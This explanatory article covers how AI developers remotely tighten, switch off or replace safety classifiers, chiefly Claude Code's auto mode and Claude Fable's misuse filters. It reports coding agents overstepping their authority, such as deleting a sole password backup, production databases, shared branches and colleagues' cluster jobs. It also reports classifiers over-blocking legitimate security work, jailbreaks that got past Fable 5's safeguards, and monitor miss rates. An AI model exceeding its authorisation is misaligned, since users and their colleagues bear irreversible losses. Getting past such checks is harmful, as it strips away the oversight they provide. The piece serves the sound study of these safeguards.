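# Emergency global controls over safety classifiers in AI products

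## Permission prompts and safety classifiers in AI agents

A safety classifier is an AI model used only to classify a request or proposed action as allowed or blocked. Developers of AI products place classifiers around their main models. If the classifiers run on the developer's servers or get their settings from there, the developer can make them stricter, replace them or switch them off for every user at once, sometimes within minutes. These global controls have become more important with agentic tools, which are AI products that can run commands, edit files and send data as well as answer questions. The best-documented cases date from 2026 and involve Claude Code, an agentic tool for programmers, and Claude Fable 5, a general-purpose model, both made by the American company Anthropic.

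### What an agentic tool does on a user's machine

Claude Code runs in a terminal, a window where programmers type commands to their computers. The user describes a task in ordinary language, and the model works in a loop that Anthropic's documentation divides into gathering context, taking action and verifying the result. To fix a failing test, for instance, the tool may run the tests, read the error messages, search for the relevant files, edit them and run the tests again, choosing each step based on the result of the last.

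Claude Code can run any command the user could type, including commands that reach databases, cloud accounts and servers the user shares with colleagues. It copies each file before editing it, so the user can undo a bad edit, but these copies can't reverse changes to remote systems. If Claude Code deletes a company's customer records or posts a password on a public site, repairing the damage depends on whatever backups and precautions exist elsewhere.

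An agent can do this sort of harm without a hostile instruction. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied harmless requests on which agents do more than the user wanted. In one scenario, the user wants a folder of five files tidied. Three of the four products tested deleted not only the rubbish but also a backup file that held the only copy of the passwords to a live system. The paper also cites real losses. In 2025, an agent from the coding platform Replit destroyed more than 1,200 records, and in 2026, an agent in the code editor Cursor erased the live PocketOS database and its backup.

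### Asking, skipping or leaving it to a classifier

The obvious safeguard for an AI agent is to ask the user before acting. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the tool waits for the user's approval before most file edits, shell commands and network connections. Users see a great many of these prompts and approve nearly all of them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports an approval rate of 93%, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports 97%. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed and only 3% of individual permission requests, and paid testers in a study commissioned by Anthropic missed most of the dangerous commands they were shown.

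Users who tire of the prompts can skip all checks. In Claude Code, the setting for this is deliberately given an off-putting name, "--dangerously-skip-permissions". By Anthropic's count, a quarter of interactive sessions start with checks bypassed. Anthropic recommends the setting only for isolated environments, where the tool can't damage anything valuable.

The third option is to have another model approve the agent's actions. This model, called an action classifier, judges whether the agent's next action is safe and whether the user has authorised it. Claude Code's version is called auto mode, and Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, presents it as a middle path between constant prompts and none. OpenAI released a counterpart for its coding agent, Codex, a few weeks later. Codex works inside a sandbox, a walled-off part of the machine, and a reviewing agent reviews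 only actions that would leave it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustration of 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stay in the sandbox and 720 go to the reviewer, which denies 7.

Both companies sell agents that can run for hours unattended, so both have a commercial reason to find that a classifier can replace the user's approval.

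### One action through auto mode

Programmers keep parallel versions of a project, called branches, on their own machines and on a shared server. In an incident from Anthropic's internal log, a user asked Claude Code to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern. Anthropic gives this as an example of what auto mode should stop, and describes the mode's checks, as of March 2026, in enough detail to trace the command through them.

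Auto mode first checks whether the deletion is exempt from review. A fixed allowlist exempts tools that can't change anything, such as those that read files or search text. Permissions the user granted in advance also exempt actions, but auto mode suspends very broad ones, such as permission to run any shell command or any Python script, because the commands that could do the most damage would then bypass the classifier. Deleting branches is not on the allowlist, and a narrow rule such as "allow running code formatters" doesn't cover it.

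The next rule exempts edits to files inside the project folder. These edits pass without review because the user can inspect and undo them through version control, which records earlier states of a project. The deletion is a shell command, so the exemption doesn't apply.

All remaining actions go to the action classifier, which in March was Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a long set of written rules. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's prose so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to approve a command, and removes the results of earlier commands because an attacker may have planted text in them. In the branch case, the classifier therefore receives the words "clean up old branches" and the delete command, but not the list of branches that the agent fetched from the server.

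The classifier works in two stages. It first gives a yes-or-no answer, quickly and with little compute, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking. Most actions pass this stage and run. If an action is flagged, the same model reviews the same input again and reasons before it decides. Anthropic gives three reasons to block deleting the branches: the request was vague, the deletion is irreversible, and the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine. These reasons reflect a general rule in the classifier's instructions that whatever the agent chose for itself counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise.

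After a block, the session continues. The agent receives the refusal with a reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach rather than a way around the block. It might delete only local branches, for example, or ask the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, auto mode reverts to manual prompts.

Before the agent reads a web page, a file or the output of a command (such as the list of branches), a separate probe on Anthropic's servers checks the text for planted instructions, an attack known as prompt injection. If the probe finds something suspicious, it attaches a warning to the text.

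Much of this design survives, including the two stages and the limits of three and twenty, but a good deal around it has moved:

- Auto mode began as an optional preview on 24 March 2026, the day on which Willison (2026), in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, wrote about it. On 14 August it became the starting mode for new sessions on three subscription plans, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists it as the starting mode on every plan by 12 November. Unattended runs start in Manual mode.
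- The default classifier is now Claude Sonnet 5. In many sessions Anthropic's server reviews actions as part of its ordinary exchange with the main model, with no separate classifier request.
- The classifier now also receives the project's standing instructions, a file called CLAUDE.md, and a report on unsaved work before any command that would discard it.
- In March the default rules blocked sending changes straight to a project's main branch. Anthropic now allows that by default.
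- An unattended run used to end when it reached the limit on blocks. It now carries on without the blocked action.
- Some rules, above all the one against sending private data outside, have become "hard" denials that no instruction from the user can clear. Ordinary blocks still yield to a specific instruction: as Anthropic puts it, asking Claude to "clean up the repo" does not authorise overwriting the shared history, while "force-push this branch" does.

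Within eight months, Anthropic both loosened and tightened the classifier (a tightening is any change that makes a classifier block more). Anthropic can also turn off auto mode from its servers, and new sessions then fall back to Manual mode.

### How often the classifier is wrong

A classifier produces a false positive when it blocks a harmless action or request, and a false negative when it lets a harmful one through. In March, Anthropic published the rates of both errors for auto mode, measured on three sets of actions.

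| | False positives, real staff traffic (10,000 actions) | False negatives, real overeager actions (52) | False negatives, synthetic data theft (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Full pipeline | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false positives but lets through more than twice as many harmful actions. At the first stage's false positive rate of 8.5%, a session would reach the limit of twenty blocks after roughly 235 harmless reviewed actions. At the 0.4% rate with both stages, it would take 5,000. Anthropic accepted the trade because a tool that ran on the first stage alone would be safer but would keep handing long tasks back to its user.

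The 17% miss rate represents about nine misses in 52 actions, with a standard 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 30%. The sample included only actions that an Anthropic employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards, so it excluded harmful actions that nobody noticed. The 10,000 ordinary actions also came from Anthropic's staff, and engineers at an AI company may work differently from other customers.

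In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. It treated "clean up the PR" (a pull request, a set of changes proposed for a project) as permission to overwrite shared history, or treated one earlier approval as ongoing permission. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. Later hardening helped against deliberate attacks. After Anthropic worked with the safety company Apollo Research, the miss rate on Apollo's synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7%, though Anthropic warns against reading 7% as the rate on real traffic.

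Outside researchers have found much higher miss rates on vague requests. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave the March version 128 tasks that made the goal clear but left the scope, possible damage or level of risk vague. The agent ran 81% of the actions that went beyond the proper scope. This was partly because project files were exempt, so 36.8% of all actions that changed something were file edits that never reached the classifier. When it did review actions, the classifier missed 70.3% of those that went too far and blocked 31.9% of the legitimate ones. Ji and colleagues chose the tasks for their ambiguity and see no contradiction with Anthropic's 17%.

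In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the same tasks on three coding agents in November. Claude Code's classifier let through 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions (54%). The checker in the Chinese tool Qwen Code let through 80%, and the one in Codex 93%. In OpenAI's own April test, which used synthetic cases and an older model, the Codex reviewer missed about 10% of overeager actions. The samples are small and the verdicts unstable. When Yang and colleagues resubmitted the same 24 actions to Claude Code's classifier, it missed 10 once and 16 another time.

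Of the 143 out-of-scope actions across the three products, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. When the researchers added a statement of scope to each request, for example that the agent may delete only artifacts that belong to a named user and project, Claude Code's miss rate fell from 67% to 8% and its false positive rate from 42% to 2%. Using a stronger checking model did not help as much.

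This only partly excuses the classifier. Anthropic instructs it to treat anything the user has not authorised as forbidden, and the test's four kinds of task are cleaning up branches, cancelling jobs, restarting services and clearing out old artifacts. A user who types "clean up old branches" today shouldn't count on the block described in Anthropic's example, and naming the branches is much safer.

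### Protecting the user and protecting others from the user

So far, this section has covered harm that an agent might do to its user or the user's employer. AI companies also run misuse classifiers to guard against harm by users. These models judge whether a user's request, or the answer to it, could help cause serious harm to others.

The Claude Fable models have classifiers of this kind. Anthropic explains in *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* that without safeguards, users could apply the models' skill in cybersecurity and biology to large-scale cyberattacks or biological weapons. The classifiers check every request and cover offensive hacking techniques, a large share of biology that has both peaceful and dangerous uses, and a narrow set of tasks in building advanced AI. They also check files, search results and other material the model reads, so text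 the user never typed can trigger a block. Most blocks lead to a fallback, in which a less capable Claude model answers instead, but attempts to extract the model's hidden reasoning get no answer. Anthropic describes the safeguards as "intentionally broad" and acknowledges false positives.

The user's consent matters more for an action classifier than for a misuse classifier. A deletion, for example, is harmful only if the user did not want it, so a clear instruction lifts most of an action classifier's blocks, and a user who dislikes the classifier can leave auto mode with a keystroke. The user's wish to go ahead does not lift a misuse classifier's block, because someone building malware also wants the answer. A Fable user can turn off the automatic switch to a weaker model, but the check stays on and the conversation pauses at the block. People who do legitimate defensive cybersecurity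 work can apply to a verification programme for the Opus models, in which Anthropic judges who they are instead of taking their word for it.

The two kinds of classifier also differ in whom their errors harm. When an action classifier misses something, the harm falls mostly on the user who chose to rely on it, whereas a misuse classifier's misses may harm strangers. When a misuse classifier blocks a harmless request, the user is left worse off for the sake of protecting those strangers.

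Action classifiers and misuse classifiers overlap somewhat. Auto mode's rules also protect third parties, such as colleagues whose jobs run on a shared computing cluster, and its hard denials override the user much as a misuse classifier does. The two systems can also interfere with each other. An action classifier is itself a model, and the text it receives is often full of alarming commands. Anthropic notes that a separate safety check sometimes refuses the classifier's request, in which case Claude Code blocks the action because it has no verdict. Yang and colleagues had a similar refusal problem when they switched the checking model to Claude Opus 5.5. It refused all 197 of the second-stage requests they sent, and the number of legitimate actions blocked in one set of 224 rose from 23 to 134.

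## Kinds of global control and how they reach users

Yang and colleagues swapped the checking model in a test. A developer can make the same swap for everyone who uses its product, often without users installing anything. A killswitch is a global control that turns a feature, mode, version or model off. Global controls differ most in how many decisions they leave to the user afterwards, even when the developer is responding to the same fault.

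### Four kinds of control

A developer can turn off an autonomous mode. If Anthropic turns off auto mode in Claude Code, users can't turn it back on. Claude Code keeps running, but users have to approve commands one by one instead of having a classifier approve them.

A developer can instead tighten a classifier, which leaves auto mode on but blocks some commands that used to run. The user can still approve a command that hits an ordinary block, but Anthropic requires the message to name both the action and the specific thing that makes it dangerous. For example, "you can force-push" is not enough unless it names the branch. An approval normally covers only one action. To run a command under a hard denial, the user has to leave auto mode. When a developer tightens a misuse classifier, the user cannot override the new blocks.

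A third control is the fallback to a weaker model, as with Claude Fable 5. Claude Code users can choose to be asked before each switch. Since 4 November 2026, if they have chosen this, Claude Code stops any subagent (a helper that the main agent starts) whose request the classifier flags, instead of moving it to another model.

Finally, a developer can withdraw a model or a version of its program. At the end of October, Anthropic announced that fast mode, a quicker way of running its Opus 4.8 model, would end on 30 November. After that, requests for fast mode would return an error instead of running at standard speed. An emergency withdrawal would look much the same to users, but without the month's notice given for this planned retirement.

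| Control | Who decides afterwards | Can the user override it? | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning off an autonomous mode | The user, command by command | No, but other modes remain | Manual mode, or a message that auto mode is unavailable |
| Tightening an action classifier | The classifier, in more cases than before | Usually, by naming the action or leaving the mode | A block, but no sign that the rule is new |
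| Sending requests to a weaker model | The misuse classifier | The user can refuse the switch but not the check | A change of model, or a pause |
| Withdrawing a version or model | The user, among what remains | No | An error, or a different model |

### Who decides when auto mode is off

If the classifier wrongly approves some type of destructive command, Anthropic could turn off auto mode, which returns every reviewed decision to the user, or tighten the classifier, which takes some decisions away from the user. Turning off auto mode seems more drastic, but it leaves the user with more authority. Whether it is safer depends on how carefully the user reads the approval prompts.

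In Anthropic's study of 1,053 paid testers, people stopped 143 of the dangerous commands they were shown (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. The gap may be smaller on real projects, because the testers worked in a test environment with nothing of their own at stake, and Anthropic published the study to justify making auto mode the default. Even so, a killswitch for auto mode makes sense mainly when the classifier has failed so badly that it does worse than a tired human, for example because attackers have found a reliable way past it.

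Auto mode suspends users' very broad permission rules, but these return as soon as the session leaves the mode. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the terminal version had created a rule pre-approving some shell commands. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have rules that are about as broad in practice, though it isn't clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with rules. For anyone with one of these broad rules, turning off auto mode would remove the classifier and leave very little other protection, because the agent's scripts would run without a prompt.

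Some users would also skip checks altogether once the prompts returned. The payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because its engineers were tired of prompts and tempted to skip checks. A killswitch that covered only auto mode would leave the unchecked mode available to these users.

In unattended runs, no user is present to make decisions. Without auto mode, Claude Code denies any action that needs approval unless someone has approved it in advance, so a nightly database cleanup job would do less of its work.

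Tightening a classifier can also return decisions to the user, because repeated blocks bring back the manual prompts. A classifier that becomes strict enough will do this again and again, each time after a good deal of wasted work. The user may have trouble telling that anything has changed, because in most sessions the only explanation for a block is the name of a rule, such as "Data Exfiltration". In September, one user reported a "Production Deploy" block on a command that built software on the user's own machine and deployed nothing, according to claudehowto's *No verdict (error)* (2026), a Japanese blog post about complaints on Claude Code's public issue tracker. Such a label doesn't show whether the cause was a new rule, a new model or an ordinary mistake.

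### How a change reaches an installed program

Claude Code is a program on the user's machine that depends on a model running elsewhere. Anthropic can change the program through an update, change what happens on its servers, or send the program new settings.

Anthropic updates Claude Code often, with seven sets of changes dated between 30 October and 10 November 2026. The 3 November set added a check that asked users before a web or shell command sent their account email address over the network. Six days later, Anthropic narrowed the check to one kind of shell command, which Claude Code now refuses without asking, so other commands and scheduled runs no longer stop at the prompt. Updates also add classifier rules, such as one introduced in version 2.1.257 that blocks requests for a cloud machine's own login credentials.

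An update can also loosen control. In *Claude Code: Anatomy of a Misfeature*, the programmer Alders (2026) describes how version 2.1.198, released on 1 July, let an agent continue by itself if the user left one of its questions unanswered for 60 seconds. Alders says the documentation was updated only afterwards. Users can turn off automatic updates, but Alders warns that this also stops updates to their plugins.

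A feature flag is a setting that an installed program fetches from the developer's server and that changes the program's behaviour without an update. Often an update installs the code for a feature and a flag later switches it on. Anthropic appears to have used this method in August to make Claude Code's auto mode the default for subscribers. The change required version 2.1.228 or later, and according to Anthropic's *Environment variables*, sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans that fetch no flags don't start in auto mode by default. A feature may also be missing from the first session after an installation or upgrade, because Claude Code is still fetching the flags, and it appears in the next session.

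Some sessions never fetch flags, including most that reach Claude through another company's cloud and those in which the user has turned off usage reporting. These sessions use the flag values built into the program, so Anthropic can't use a flag to hold a feature back in them. Until version 2.1.302, for example, unattended runs that fetched no flags could start in auto mode. Anthropic reaches these sessions by other means. Since version 2.1.282, they send actions to the server for review by default. Since 6 November, Anthropic has had Claude Code ask the user or deny the action if the server can't check it. Before then, Claude Code made its own classifier request instead. Sessions on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms kept the older arrangement.

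Review on the developer's server is the most direct route, because the program needs no new instructions. If Anthropic replaces the model on its server or rewrites the model's rules, the change applies to the next action the server reviews. Anthropic has moved auto mode's checks to the server in stages, by type of session and account, so a "global" control may not reach everyone on the same day. Users can look up whether the server reviews their session and print the rules built into their installed version, but neither will alert them to a stricter check on the server.

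The stages depended on minimum versions, which are also a kind of control. Terminal sessions on subscription plans needed version 2.1.271 for server review, and those on Enterprise plans needed 2.1.278. A program too old to support a new check keeps using the old one. A developer that can't accept this can refuse to serve old versions, which forces users to update before they can continue working.

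Claude Code also fetches managed settings from Anthropic's server. An organisation's administrator chooses these settings and imposes them on members' copies of the tool. Since 31 October, settings delivered this way have applied without an approval prompt, and Claude Code has rejected any stored copy that fails verification.

### Turning off auto mode during a session

Suppose an engineer has left Claude Code in auto mode to move a company's tests to a new framework, and at 10:05 Anthropic turns off auto mode on its servers.

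At first nothing changes on the engineer's machine. The program is the same version, and its settings file may still name auto mode as the default. Then the session receives a server response that auto mode is off. Anthropic documents what happens next but not how long the response takes to arrive, so an agent already at work might run more commands before it does.

Once the session has the answer, auto mode stays off until the session ends. The next command that the classifier would have reviewed needs the engineer's permission, unless an earlier permission covers it. Auto mode disappears from the modes the engineer can step through with a keystroke. A second session opened in another window starts in Manual mode, whatever mode the settings file specifies.

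If Anthropic fixes the fault and turns the mode back on at 10:20, the engineer's first session doesn't recover, and the engineer has to start a new one. Agents can work for hours, so a fifteen-minute server interruption could leave a long task waiting all afternoon for someone to approve its next command.

When Claude Code reports that auto mode is unavailable, the user may not be able to tell why. Anthropic advises users to check their account, model and settings files first, and says it may have turned the mode off or the server may have rejected the account. An administrator's ban is easier to recognise because a running session then shows "auto mode disabled by settings".

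Any such switch is hardest to apply to sessions already under way. Anthropic's *Changelog* says that version 2.1.251 fixed a fault in which an administrator's ban on auto mode did not stop sessions already using it. Before that fix, an administrator who imposed the ban because an agent was doing damage would have stopped auto mode in future sessions but not in the session doing the damage.

If Anthropic had tightened the classifier on its server at 10:05, the change would have applied to the next action the engineer's session sent for review. The status bar would still have shown auto mode.

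### When the check gives no verdict

Any remote check can fail because the server is overloaded, the connection drops, or the program can't read the answer. A system fails closed if it blocks an action when the safety check gives no usable answer, and fails open if it lets the action run.

In auto mode, Claude Code fails closed, denying any action for which the server returns no verdict. After ten responses in a row with no verdict, it can stop work altogether. Anthropic lists separate error messages for several such failures, including one for a session too long for the classifier to process.

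*The server-side auto mode classifier gave no verdict (error)* (claudehowto, 2026) collected user complaints from September 2026 that Claude Code could read files but could not edit them or run commands. Even a command to list a folder's contents failed, as did commands that users had approved in advance. One user recorded failures at six times between 06:32 and 12:55 UTC. Several users got Claude Code working again by leaving auto mode. The blogger suspected a temporary fault on Anthropic's servers but did not reproduce it or establish the cause.

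When Anthropic deliberately turns auto mode off, the user decides whether an action runs, but during an outage like this Claude Code denies the action, and the user gets no say without working out that switching modes will help. Denial is clearly the better error for an irreversible deletion, but refusing to list a folder protects nothing and wastes the user's time. A developer that fails closed needs a reliable server, because every outage unintentionally tightens the controls for everyone.

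Some checks in Claude Code fail open. When a subagent finishes, the classifier reviews its work before the main agent reads the report. If the classifier is unavailable, the main agent still gets the report, with a note to verify the work. Hooks, checks that developers and organisations write themselves, can also fail open. On 3 November Anthropic added an option for some hooks that makes a failed check block the action "instead of letting it run".

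The same choice arises when the person who should answer is away. For the most dangerous deletions, such as erasing the user's home directory, auto mode in the terminal shows a prompt with a two-minute countdown and denies the command if nobody responds. With the 60-second timer that Alders criticised, the agent went ahead if nobody responded. The July timer applied to questions about direction, where a wrong guess often does little harm, so the two defaults may be consistent. But a question such as "which database should I use?" can matter as much as a permission prompt.

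### What the source leak of March 2026 added

On 31 March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published Claude Code's source code. According to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code*, a routine update included an internal debugging file that pointed to an archive of nearly 2,000 files. Engadget's *Claude Code leak suggests Anthropic is working on a 'Proactive' mode* reports that the update was version 2.1.88 and that users copied the code more than 50,000 times on the code-sharing site GitHub. Anthropic blamed human error in packaging the release and said the leak exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials.

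News reports show that the code contained many feature flags. Axios reported dozens for capabilities that appeared finished but had not shipped, such as an assistant that keeps working while the user is idle. Techzine's *Claude Code leak exposes many of Anthropic's secrets* describes a flag aimed at distillation, the training of a rival model on Claude's outputs. It would call tools that don't exist to spoil the rival's training data, rather than block suspicious traffic.

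A server can't change some flags in source code because the developer fixes their values when building the program. Axios' figure of "dozens" doesn't separate these from flags whose values the program fetches from a server, so it isn't a count of what Anthropic could change remotely.

The claim that the code contained "six or more" killswitches comes from blogs, and neither Axios nor Techzine mentions them. The most detailed post, *What the Claude Code Source Tells Us About Trust* (2026), promotes Rampart, a product that enforces rules outside the agent, which creates an incentive to make readers distrust built-in controls. *Claude Code Leak*, a post written for journalists, takes the same figure from another website, so it adds little independent support.

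According to the Rampart post, one remote flag turned auto mode's classifier on or off, and another set the mode to enabled, opt-in or disabled. Separate killswitches covered the unchecked mode, voice input, groups of cooperating agents and versions of the program. The version switch's name, "tengu_max_version_config", suggests a cap on the newest version, which would help keep users off a faulty release. Flags could differ by account, organisation or test group. The post also reports a complaint that such flags change the product's behaviour without users' consent, but acknowledges that they have legitimate uses.

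The post seems to blur Anthropic's authority over users with that of employers. It reports that Claude Code checked for managed settings every hour and closed if the user rejected a change marked as dangerous, and it presents this as Anthropic's control over users. But Anthropic's documentation describes these settings as the organisation's own, so the hourly check is at least partly evidence of what employers can do.

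The documentation confirms the remote switch for auto mode but doesn't mention Anthropic using it. The known remote changes are less drastic. Anthropic made auto mode the default and moved the checks to its servers, and it described both changes publicly. A killswitch in the code is good evidence that Anthropic prepared for an emergency, but it doesn't show that anyone has used it.

A disputed case from October would go further. *Claude Code reportedly blocks game clones* (VPNLab.io, 2026) relays users' claims that Anthropic's servers had begun sending Claude Code a rule against recreating existing video games. The rule was reportedly added directly to the model's instructions, with no setting that let users remove it. Anthropic had neither announced nor confirmed the change by 30 October. If the users are right, Anthropic can restrict what the agent will build without changing a classifier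 or issuing an update, and for reasons largely unrelated to protecting the user's machine.

The leak may also have made emergencies more likely. A security expert told Fortune (2026) that details of Anthropic's internal systems could help sophisticated attackers work around its safeguards.

### Codex and other agents

OpenAI also changes Auto-review, the reviewer in Codex, after release. Anthropic commissioned tests comparing the two products, using versions available on 17 July. When it published the comparison in August, it noted that OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review the week before, which could change the results.

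Tightening OpenAI's reviewer would probably affect a smaller share of an agent's actions than tightening auto mode would. As the illustration by Trębacz and colleagues showed, most actions stay inside the sandbox, so even a reviewer that denied everything would stop only the few that leave it. Those few are also the most likely to affect other people and systems.

GitHub, Google and xAI offer coding agents that depend on models running on remote servers. Whoever runs those servers can withdraw or replace a model for every user at once, without changing anything on their machines. This doesn't establish whether GitHub Copilot, Google's agents or xAI's Grok Build have a separate remote switch for autonomous operation, or whether they fail closed. Anthropic's design isn't evidence of either, because its competitors may have made different choices.

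## The argument for changing every user's safeguards at once

When a developer tightens a classifier for everyone, the tool gets worse for many people who have done nothing wrong and face no danger. The argument for doing it anyway has four premises:

1. All users share one classifier, so one weakness exposes them all.
2. Attacks can spread faster than a developer can ask users for permission or persuade them to update.
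3. Some of the harm falls on third parties, and a user can't sign away someone else's safety.
4. A developer can usually undo a wrong block, whereas some harms are permanent.

Together, these arguments suggest that a developer should tighten safeguards first and explain the change later. They are much stronger for misuse classifiers than for action classifiers, and each is weaker than it first looks.

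### One weakness, many users

Anthropic ships every user of auto mode the same fixed template of instructions for interpreting an action and reading the user's permission. Users can customise only what the classifier trusts, blocks and exempts. Anyone who finds a type of command that the classifier misjudges because of the template can therefore expect the same mistake on other people's machines.

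Sharing a classifier also makes it possible to repair it for everyone. Jailbreaks are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards. The *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) warns that publishing jailbreak findings is especially risky for open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, because no one can patch all the copies.

But a shared weakness doesn't put all users in the same danger, and it may give attackers nothing new. In June 2026, Amazon researchers got past Claude Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), many weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model the company tested could write the same exploit code. If so, closing the gap in Fable did very little to hinder attackers. Anthropic had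 an interest in playing down the finding, though, and the US government took it far more seriously.

One fix can reach every user because they all share a classifier, but whether they all need the fix depends on what an attacker gains and how many users the attack reaches.

### Hours to find, weeks to fix

Experts can find jailbreaks quickly. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. A universal jailbreak is a single method that works on many different forbidden requests. The institute also got past Fable 5's safeguards within hours in single exchanges and within days in longer agentic work.

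These figures measure how fast specialists find a jailbreak, not how fast criminals start using it. But once someone posts a working prompt online, using it takes little skill. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that many people who find jailbreaks publish them on X because the companies' reporting schemes would require them to keep quiet.

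Developers are often much slower than this premise requires. The US government restricted Fable 5 on 12 June, three days after its release, and the model returned on 1 July with a new classifier. CNAS says the government acted after Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and take the model offline. Other companies have done worse. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent xAI a universal jailbreak, with evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Google has said that fixing such problems takes "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

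Stopping a model is much faster than repairing its classifier, though. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 as soon as the government's order took effect, while the better classifier took more than two weeks. The need for speed is therefore a good reason for a crude, temporary measure, but not for a lasting change made without notice, because a company that spends two weeks training a classifier has time to write to its users.

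Asking users can also be fast when the safeguard is an action classifier. When Anthropic made auto mode the default in August, it told users who had chosen another default that they might see a one-time prompt asking whether they wanted to switch. A similar prompt could offer stricter checks during an attack, and it would probably reach people at their keyboards about as quickly as a server change. It wouldn't help with unattended runs, and some users would dismiss it without reading it, so there is still a case for tightening the checks in those sessions before asking.

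### Harm to people who never agreed

Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite a report that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members to jailbreak AI models so that they can design explosives and plan attacks. They add that Russian cybercriminals have also used jailbreaks. The victims of such attacks have no say in how the attacker uses an AI model, so a user's consent to the risks of an unrestricted model does not cover the risks to other people.

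The third parties that an action classifier protects are mostly the user's colleagues. In one incident from Anthropic's log, a user asked the agent to "cancel my job" on a shared computing cluster. The agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though it could have belonged to someone else. In another case, auto mode stopped an agent from killing processes across about two thousand pods (small groups of running programs) and from making deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. An employee can't accept that loss on behalf of the people whose jobs were running, but the employer often can, which is a reason to leave such rules to the organisation's administrator instead of the AI company.

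Blocks can also hurt third parties, which is a harder problem for this premise. If a hospital's security team can't get help with an intrusion, patients suffer too. Anthropic's classifiers did block some work of this kind. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that the revised classifier triggers less often on incident response, containment and the patching of known flaws. Penetration testing, in which a company hires people to break into its own systems, remained blocked. Anthropic said in July that it expected to keep blocking such work until it could better limit access to "known good actors".

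The interests of strangers can therefore count for or against a block, but the premise does establish that the user's consent isn't enough to settle the matter.

### Who would take an opt-out

Letting users opt out of a tightened misuse classifier would defeat the purpose of tightening it. Someone trying to build malware would be the first to opt out, while most harmless users would never touch the setting. Asking for a reason wouldn't help much, because attackers can lie. In Anthropic's tests, the model behind Fable 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 did.

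A verification programme, like the one for the Opus models, is a safer kind of exception because it keeps out many of the people who would abuse an opt-out. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that organisations have to apply through such programmes to use Claude Mythos 5.2, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 but looser safeguards. Verification is slow, though, and of little use to someone whose work has just been interrupted because safeguards were suddenly tightened.

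The same reasoning is much weaker for an action classifier that protects only the user, who bears most of the risk of declining it. An outsider who plants instructions in a web page can't opt out on the user's behalf. Users can already leave auto mode, so Anthropic could hardly object in principle to a button that restores the previous level of strictness.

Some of auto mode's rules protect colleagues' work or an employer's secrets, and the user alone shouldn't be able to waive those. A user who doesn't know about an attack also can't sensibly decide whether to accept the risk, but that is a reason to tell them about the attack, and the user can still make the choice.

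### Wrong blocks and lasting harm

Anthropic says a false positive in auto mode results in "a single retry". A developer can also loosen a misuse classifier for everyone as easily as it tightened it. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August, while still barring work in fields such as virology and toxicology. But nobody can restore a database erased along with its only backup, or take back instructions that have already reached a terrorist.

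However, loosening a rule doesn't give back the time that users lost while it was in force. The biologists lost about the first two months after Fable 5's launch. Sometimes a wrong block also causes lasting harm. Willison (2026) quotes a security test in which Claude noticed malicious software running on the machine and tried to stop it. In a few runs, auto mode denied the command, so the software kept running.

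Both that command and the one that nearly wrecked the training jobs would have killed running processes. A rule that blocked every such command would have protected the malware as well as the cluster.

The fourth premise is true of most blocks, but a developer can't assume it for every type of action. The assumption is safest when someone is present to run the blocked command by hand. If a classifier wrongly blocks a clean-up command during an unattended run, the mistake may go unnoticed until morning.

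### Acting on suspect accounts alone

A developer could leave the classifier as it is and suspend only the accounts that seem to be misusing the model. Anthropic already looks for patterns of misuse after the fact. Everyone else would keep a working tool, so the developer should try this first whenever it is likely to work.

To restrict only the attackers, the developer has to know who they are. A successful jailbreak has already got past the system meant to catch harmful requests, and someone who loses one account can open another. A developer may also know little about its users. In the June episode, the government's order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

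If a single skilled team has the technique and keeps it private, suspending that team's accounts may be enough. If anyone can copy it from a public post, there are soon too many suspects to identify in time. CNAS suggests different responses for different levels of risk, from patching the jailbreak, to broader safeguard corrections and identity checks, to cutting off public access.

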